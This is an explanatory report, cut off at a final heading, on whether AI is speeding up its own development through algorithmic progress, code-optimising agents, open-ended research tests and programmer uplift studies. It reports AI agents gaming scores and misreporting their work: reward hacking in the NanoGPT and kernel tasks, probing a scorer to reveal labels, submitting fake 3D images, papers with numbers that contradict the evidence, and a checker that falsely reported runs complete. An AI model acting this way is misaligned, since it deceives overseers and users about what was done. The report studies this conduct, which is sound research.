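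Earlier work implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They measured the effect of some important improvements by removing them from small models, and took estimates for others from the literature. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. After allowing for the fact that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, they could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold at the largest scale. They also found that progress for small models had been far slower than previously assumed.

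Some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from having more compute. Suppose someone invents a method whose advantage doubles whenever compute grows tenfold, and then research stops. If companies keep multiplying their compute by 4.5 each year for 11 years, the method's advantage will still grow about 145-fold. A company with a fixed supply of chips would get none of that increase.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) acknowledges that algorithmic progress might be much slower if companies couldn't keep enlarging their training runs. If so, past efficiency gains would be a less reliable guide to what AI researchers could achieve with fixed compute. He thinks METR's failure to find bottlenecks at Anthropic is some evidence against such a slowdown, but he still considers a compute bottleneck plausible.

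Tadepalli uses a 2025 estimate that algorithms produced 46% of the growth in the time horizon, with a plausible range of 31% to 71%, and that compute produced the rest. With the four-month doubling time, the central estimate implies that better algorithms alone would have lengthened the horizon about 2.4-fold a year and additional compute alone about 2.8-fold. Together, these factors multiply to the observed growth of almost sevenfold.

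### The faster pace since 2024

Self-sustaining acceleration would shorten the doubling time, so the change from seven months to about four needs an explanation. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 far better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But the early part of a hyperbola looks much like an exponential, and most of the speed-up appeared in later data.

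Companies also began to spend much more compute on reinforcement learning during this period. *METR Time Horizons* contrasts the recent tenfold growth per year with about threefold growth before 2024, and projects that the pace will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% of its training compute multiplies its reinforcement learning compute by 50, on top of any growth in the total. Reallocating the other half could only double it again, so further growth would depend mostly on growth in total training compute.

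The pattern of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers and reinforcement learning can reward the correct ones. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models had no external tools. However, the data for that benchmark covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

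AI's help with research might also have made the time horizon grow faster. Reinforcement learning would have the same effect, so measurements of the time horizon can't separate the two.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. A slowdown in compute growth then affects the time horizon directly, through smaller training runs, and indirectly, through slower discovery of better algorithms. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate should be proportional to that of compute, since both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

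Jones's equation gives the same result if φ is below 1 and experimental compute is the research effort, because algorithmic efficiency and the horizon then each grow at a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate. The following table shows the effect of halving compute's growth rate, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, if the horizon's doubling time starts at 4.3 months.

| Assumption about algorithms | Doubling time after the slowdown |
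|---|---|
| They supply 46% of the growth and do not slow down | 5.9 months |
| They slow down in proportion to compute | 8.6 months |

Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Growth in chip supply has slowed since 2023, although companies can still devote a larger share of their chips to the biggest training runs.

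This forecast would be too pessimistic if AI could make up for the missing compute with better research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that self-sustaining acceleration won't happen, so their model can't show that it won't. But the model shows that growing compute is enough to explain the steady exponential growth from 2019 to 2025, without AI contributing to its own development.

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every six to seven months, while training compute doubled about every five and a half months. Because task length grew no faster than compute, the long-run trend leaves little for recursive improvement to explain. Progress that speeds up relative to its inputs would be stronger evidence, such as the break in Anthropic's trend that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined with access to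 the company's internal data.

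## AI agents that speed up training code

Several groups have measured AI's contribution to its own development more directly by giving agents the code that trains or runs AI models and recording how much faster the agents make it. Some of the speed-ups are very large. But they all come from tasks with a fixed goal and a score that a program can compute, and most were measured only once, so it is much less clear that one speed-up leads to the next.

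### Propose, run, score, keep

These agents share a method, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes for AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's agent for improving algorithms. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores the first one. AlphaEvolve then puts earlier programs from a database into a prompt, and language models suggest changes to the code. The evaluator scores each changed program. The best of those that still work correctly go into the database, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety among the stored programs so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

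The agent can find useful changes without understanding why they work. If one change in thirty helps, an agent that tests hundreds of them will find several. But it needs a reliable score that takes little compute to obtain, and many ideas in AI research need a full training run before anyone can tell whether they work. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) notes that agents can propose solutions far faster than they can evaluate them, and adds a model that ranks untested ideas so the agent can try the most promising ones first. This led to better results from the same budget, although each test still used as much of it as before. Some research has no score at all. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents ran real experiments on two such questions without substantively answering them.

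### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve has the longest record of use inside a company that builds frontier models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent made an important kernel in the Gemini language models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The agent also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. That rule had been in use for over a year and freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5% and removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU.

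The 23% kernel speedup produced the 1% reduction in training time. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 19% less time, so this kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the original training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have reduced training time by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped to speed up the training of later Geminis. This feedback loop is real but weak. If training becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models, developers gain 1% every three or four days. Dozens of similar improvements would add up to a more substantial gain, but each would have to come from a different part of the training run or from a better idea about the same part.

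The savings in engineers' time look larger. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Its *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had taken people months. The company now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs, and the circuit change has gone into the chip.

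The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, while Google's own gain, on Gemini, was 1%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Google's engineers had already spent years optimising Gemini's training code, which left much less to improve.

### A 52-fold speed-up and an 11% one

Anthropic tests every new Claude model on the same task, which is to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

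This is strong evidence that the models have become better at optimising code, because the task stayed the same while the results improved. Anthropic warns against treating 52 as a real-world training speed-up, since the figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if that code ran at less than 2% of its achievable speed. The human figure is the time needed to reach a 4-fold speed-up, so it doesn't show how much a researcher could speed up the code in a week or a month.

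*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a similar experiment, called autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026 on code he had already tuned by hand. An agent edited the code for training a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one chip, and checked how well it predicted text. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped and could be combined. Together they reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%.

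About 3% of the changes succeeded, with an average improvement of roughly half a per cent each. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them novel research. Many adjusted numerical settings. Some changed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and a gain from a new seed may be luck.

### The apple-picking model

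Cunningham and Shetty compare an agent to a robot picking apples. The robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

s × e^(−px − qy) + (1 − s) × e^(−px)

Here s is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x is the money spent on people and y is the money spent on robots. The constants p and q measure how quickly people and robots find apples. Robot spending appears only in the first term, so no amount of it can remove the apples on the upper branches.

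Suppose the robot can reach 30% of the apples and finds those ten times as fast as a person for the same money. With p at 0.1 and q at 1 per thousand dollars, the results are:

| Amount spent | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The AI agent is ahead of people until the budget reaches about $3,400. After that, running it twice as long achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that an agent in early 2026 could find improvements equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work, but a second run would not find as much again. Once the agent has found the easy improvements, people continue improving the code at the same proportional rate as before, from a better starting point.

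In the apple-picking model, each new AI model causes a one-time jump in progress, because it can reach a little higher than the last. Most economic models of AI research instead assume that better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. The jumps sustain themselves only if there are enough apples just above the current reach. Suppose that a robot one centimetre taller can reach two more apples, and that each extra apple makes the next robot 0.4 centimetres taller. The next robot then gains 0.8 centimetres, the one after that gains 0.64, and the growth dies out. If each apple added 0.6 centimetres, each robot would gain more than the last. The threshold is 0.5 centimetres per apple, where each gain equals the one before, and it corresponds to Burtsev's reproduction number of 1.

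Cunningham and Shetty expect the shape of the tree to vary between parts of AI development. Prompts and the software around a model are cheap to test, so agents can probably improve them a lot. The main training run may have fewer easy improvements left, because testing whether a change works at full size requires a long and expensive experiment. They acknowledge that their model omits an important effect, that each human discovery can create new opportunities for agents. If a researcher invents a new type of network, for example, an agent can spend the following week tuning it.

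### METR's expenditure horizon

Agents sometimes beat long-standing human records. Amazon, which supplies computing power to the start-up Recursive, reports that Recursive's automated research system beat a human leaderboard record that had stood for two years. But a record doesn't show whether people would have got further with the same money. METR (2026) proposed a measure that makes this comparison, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement, with the agent ahead on smaller budgets and people ahead on larger ones. It corresponds to the $3,400 in the apple example.

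METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and reduced the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked a language model to estimate how much work each record took. METR concluded that a 1% speed-up had recently taken about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

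METR then started six AI models from the 78th record, which took about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, a horizon of $3,300. METR estimates that people would have made it about 4% faster with $10,000. By then, people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

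The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to include, but called most of them "fiddling with knobs". The exception was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds text to the chips, which reduced training time by about 0.4%. For comparison, a person working on the speedrun in 2024 invented Muon, a new rule for updating a model's internal numbers during training, which reduced training time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including one with a trillion parameters.

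These horizons are rough. If people can get a 1% speed-up for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but one of the human contributors said that ideas were the bottleneck, not compute. A more economical agent would spend less on each speed-up, but METR doubts that it would find many more speed-ups.

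The results also describe agents working alone, and a researcher working with an agent might do better than either would alone. They are already dated, because METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. The horizon rose from nothing to $3,300 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, so newer models may well have passed that figure.

Human progress in the contest offers some support for compounding. The cost of each 1% speed-up stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, this corresponds to a φ of about 1, compared with 0.8 for chips. With φ that high, even a small contribution from AI would raise the total elasticity E above 1. METR doubts that the cost would stay so stable over a wider range. The cost had risen before then, since early speed-ups cost only about $200 per 1%,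 mostly because contributors could copy techniques that others had already developed.

### Ceilings and flawed scores

As a program approaches the maximum speed that its chip allows, each gain is smaller than the last. If the program starts at half that speed and an agent closes half of the remaining gap each time, the program becomes 50% faster, then 17%, then 7%. Anthropic's 52-fold result is therefore weak evidence of what the next model could do with the same code, and even weaker evidence of what it could do with code that engineers have already optimised.

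The ceiling applies only while the calculation stays the same, and a better algorithm may need far less calculation to produce an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, more than faster kernels alone could have achieved. Whether gains from agents can compound therefore depends on whether the agents move from tuning existing methods to inventing new ones, such as the Muon optimizer.

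The score can also limit how much an agent improves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish. The researchers developed a method intended to avoid that limit. Well before reaching it, however, an agent may find ways to raise its score without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking.

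METR saw AI agents save time in the NanoGPT contest with changes that the maintainer would have rejected because they depend too closely on the exact target accuracy. Opus 4.8 let training continue past its scheduled end and stopped it as soon as the model being trained reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network when the model was very close to the target.

Random variation in timing can mislead an agent in much the same way. Suppose an agent times 650 versions of a program, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced, and none is actually faster. If random variation typically changes the measured time by 0.3%, the version with the fastest time will appear about 0.9% faster, which is nearly as large as the real gains in METR's experiment. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 both reported progress that disappeared when METR timed their programs again.

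### Does the next improvement take less work?

Under Sunehag's test, self-improvement is recursive only if the next improvement takes less work or is larger for the same resources. Moore's law failed this test, and most of these experiments did not measure either condition. Google DeepMind compares AlphaEvolve with human engineers, not with a version of AlphaEvolve whose underlying model was trained without AlphaEvolve's help. Karpathy's agent improved a small language model that was not used to run the agent.

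Anthropic and METR come closer to showing recursive improvement, because both found that newer models achieve more than older ones from the same starting point. This is evidence that more capable models are better at optimising code, but recursive improvement also requires those optimisations to help produce more capable models. Mythos Preview is a better optimiser than Opus 4 for many reasons, including human research and additional compute, and neither experiment shows how much of the difference came from improvements that earlier models had found.

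*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system of two nested loops built by Weco AI, a company that makes research agents. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise its score on tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness, the code that controls which ideas it pursues and what it remembers. The underlying language models stay the same. Every version of the research agent gets the same budget, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees.

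Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven were kept. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four other benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting that was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. Two more runs of the experiment produced two and four successful rewrites.

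The improved agent explores several strategies at once instead of always refining its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts rather than the full record. This made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

Reward hacking also became less common, although nobody had selected for that. Weco asked the agents to speed up kernels in isolation, then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether the speedups carried over. There were only 38 cases. The starting agent cheated in 21 of them (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%), and the agent developed by Weco's engineers in 15.

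Weco's own agent ran the outer loop, so two years of engineering went into every rewrite, and the result doesn't show that AI did that work in eight days. The main run also wasn't fully recursive, because the outer agent never changed as it improved the research agent. The successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and showed no sign of becoming more frequent.

Weco therefore ran what it calls an ignition test. It put the research agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's own agent in the same role. Each completed three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The self-improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while Weco's agent needed about 40. If that difference were real, it would be the recursive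 gain that Sunehag's test requires. But the results varied so much between runs that Weco considers the test inconclusive, and it says doing enough runs to settle the question would be too expensive.

A failed test would not rule out faster progress. Sunehag points out that each improvement can take more total computation but less human effort, which speeds up research if people's time is the main limit. AlphaEvolve's two-day search for cache rules fits that description because it replaced months of human work, whether or not the next search is easier.

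## AI agents given open-ended research and ordinary jobs

Researchers often have no fixed goal or automatic score, unlike an agent that speeds up code. They must decide which ideas to test, what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. If AI improved only at scored tasks, these decisions would become the bottleneck. In 2026 several groups tested agents on work without an automatic score, both in science and in ordinary freelance jobs.

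### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test called a shadow evaluation. Researchers led by a team at Princeton University give an AI agent the main question of an unpublished paper. The paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question. Ordinary peer review is much less consistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would fail a second review.

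The Princeton team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether changing a language model's internal numbers can control its personality traits. The other was about how to design a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credit for GPUs. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

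Engineering was not the problem, since the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had instead expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too quickly, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the detector project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and later wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work. One grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

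AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults while the agents still had time to fix them. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right, both papers would fail about half the time, so the two rejections are only weak evidence against it. The detailed reasons for the rejections are better evidence, especially since GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when the team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's own agent software.

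The design may also have put the agents at a disadvantage. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents could read these conditions in advance, and each agent wrote a paper for every proposal.

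None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a separate integrity check. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, and the reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, whereas the Princeton team had found no significant cheating by the same model. The difference may be partly due to how strict the check was, since a single violation was enough to fail a paper.

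The strict standard also doesn't show how close some papers came to meeting it. If a paper had 20 independent requirements and the agent had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 3% of the time. The share of requirements met is therefore more informative, and it rose between successive models.

| Agent | Scientists' requirements met | Papers that passed the integrity check |
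|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 11 of 15 |

GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead over the other models is less certain than the general improvement.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts to find out what went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two settings but scheduled some of them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the schedule instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed a missed requirement but reported it instead of trying to fix it, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had done. The agents had no time limit, but an agent's longer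 runs did not clearly produce better papers than its shorter ones.

### The weak-supervisor project

Agents did far better on an open research problem whose results were scored. The problem, from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label its training examples. It stands in for a future when people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

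The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's best accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

Here the strong model's best accuracy means its accuracy when trained on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked a total of 800 hours over five days and scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, the humans would have raised accuracy from 60% to 64.6%, and the agents would have raised it to 79.4%.

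The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They started with the humans' code, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* plots their progress from the humans' score. They also worked many more hours than the humans. Two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112 hours in a week. But agent time cost only $22 an hour, so a laboratory could easily afford the extra hours.

People also chose the problem, designed the scoring and gave each agent a different direction to explore. When Wen and colleagues left out the directions, the agents converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, and some exploited this, for example by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

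The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked only on mathematics. The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, within the range of random variation. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly, but so far the project has made a small test model much better without measurably improving Claude.

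Opus 4.8 is newer and more capable than Opus 4.6, yet it failed both open-ended shadow evaluations, doing worse than Opus 4.6 did on the scored question. The type of task therefore probably mattered more than the model. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents succeeded, but again on problems that public benchmarks already measure.

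### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested research judgement on a smaller scale. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, each just before the researcher took a detour. It showed each Claude model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

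With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time.

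Suppose every decision in a research project resembled those in one of these two sets, and a model beat the human in 64% of the bad moments and 20% of the good ones. The model would beat the human more than half the time only if the human went wrong in at least 68% of decisions. Such a model could still be very useful as a second opinion if the researcher could recognise its better suggestions.

Anthropic also reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended programming sessions, where the engineer doesn't know what the solution will look like. That rate, as judged by another copy of Claude, had risen 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude had to work out its own method,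 but it could check its fix by whether the crashes stopped.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects outside research, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

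The index contains 240 projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元. The figures for November 2026 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent | Published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
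| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months but can grow only another 2.4-fold before reaching 100%. Part of the rise came from better software around the models. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models.

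This is strong evidence that agents can improve quickly at work that isn't scored automatically. However, a freelancer's client explains what to deliver, and a professional has already shown that the project is possible, whereas a researcher may not know whether their question has an answer.

The human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI could replace them. According to 新智元, AI graders put GPT-5.5's automation rate at nearly three times its true value and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished model, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the file and inspecting the shape. An agent trained on scores from a grader that didn't open the file would learn to produce more such fakes.

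### Mathematics, software flaws and algorithms

AI's most famous discoveries are in mathematics. In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of eighteen problems that Stephen Smale set in 1998 for the next century. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies large integers in slightly fewer steps than most experts thought possible, and in November mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results can be very hard to find, but a proof can be checked line by line, sometimes by computer.

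Individual discoveries don't show whether a whole field is moving faster, so METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the overall rate of public discoveries up to August 2026, whether or not anyone had credited them to AI.

The clearest acceleration was in disclosures of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Firefox's count rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, although exploitation often comes months or years after discovery.

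METR considers an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, compared with 377 in January, but the count doesn't show how valuable the papers are. Solving a problem from a well-known list of open problems is better evidence of important work, but few of these are solved in any year. METR found three that AI had helped to solve in 2026.

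METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gain came from changes credited to AI. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but human contributors had made comparable gains before. AI has also set records in the NanoGPT contest, but it hasn't made a large difference to the contest's overall progress.

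This is puzzling because agents can score their own attempts in most of these contests. METR suggests several possible reasons. People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities; Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model to do so. The remaining improvements to well-studied algorithms may be unusually hard for AI to find. AI companies may also have found better algorithms and kept them secret, in which case the public record would understate progress in the area that matters most for recursive improvement.

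### Why some work improves faster

Much of the difference between fields comes from how hard it is to check results. Software can confirm in seconds that an attack works, but an expert needs days to grade a research paper properly, so the Princeton team could study only two. Quick tests are also less reliable than they look. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes from recent agents that had passed a standard programming benchmark.

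Quick feedback lets an agent correct its mistakes. In the weak-supervisor project, each training run took less than two hours, so 800 hours was enough for at least 400 runs even if each agent did only one at a time. An agent that had to wait a month for each result would learn very little in a year, however reliable the results were.

Mathematicians can also let AI try many open problems and publish only the successes. Suppose an AI could solve 2% of a list of 1,000 open problems. It would produce 20 discoveries, some perhaps famous, but a researcher whose project depended on one particular problem would have only a 2% chance of getting an answer. AI developers can likewise try many small ideas and keep the ones that work, but sometimes they need to solve a specific problem before a training run can continue.

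Finally, models have fewer examples of the research process to learn from. Scientists usually publish the approach that worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed, so papers contain little about when to give up on an idea. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every failed attempt, and that developers could train later models on these records.

All four differences can shrink. Better AI reviewers would make checking easier, and the agents' own records would supply some of the missing data. But progress in public algorithm contests has not accelerated, which suggests that an automatic score and quick feedback are not always enough.

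### Can models learn research taste?

Research taste is the ability to choose promising problems and approaches. Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. The rising scores on the next-step test and the scientists' follow-up papers give this view some support. Anthropic also argues that AI could speed up research considerably even without taste, because paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and most progress between them is incremental.

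Wen and colleagues question whether taste is necessary at all. If it only means picking directions that turn out well, agents might do as well by trying many different ones, but this takes more experiments. If a good researcher's ideas work one time in four and an agent's one time in twenty, the agent needs about 16 more experiments for each success. Those cost $1,600 at $100 an experiment, probably less than the researcher's time, but $16 million at $1 million an experiment. In the weak-supervisor project, people also had to assign the agents different directions to get enough variety.

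Reinforcement learning might improve research taste directly if developers had a reliable way to judge research. The shadow evaluations don't establish that AI reviewers are reliable enough for this. Most of them rejected both papers, as the human experts did, but neither paper was good, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

Developers could instead reward choices that lead to good results. They could collect thousands of examples from small experiments that take an hour or two, but far fewer from the largest training runs, which take months to produce results. Models may therefore learn to make good choices about small experiments long before they can be trusted to decide how to train a frontier model.

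## How much faster AI makes programmers and researchers

AI can speed up research without directing it, because researchers can give agents the routine work and make the decisions themselves. The usual measure is uplift, which is how many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe how much work the same person would have done last month without AI.

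### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement, though it is now mostly of historical interest, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They ran a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years working on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it.

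Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

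The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but they misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, including much that the AI did not take into account, so it had less to offer them than it would a newcomer.

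Counting lines of code would have given the opposite result. On tasks with AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast the work would take. Some earlier field studies counted lines or finished changes and reported gains of 14% to 51%, but Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without any increase in productivity.

The slowdown is weak evidence about current AI, which can complete far longer tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. The gap between what people believed about AI's effect on their speed and the measured effect matters more, because most later figures on uplift depend on such beliefs.

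### Why METR could not repeat the trial

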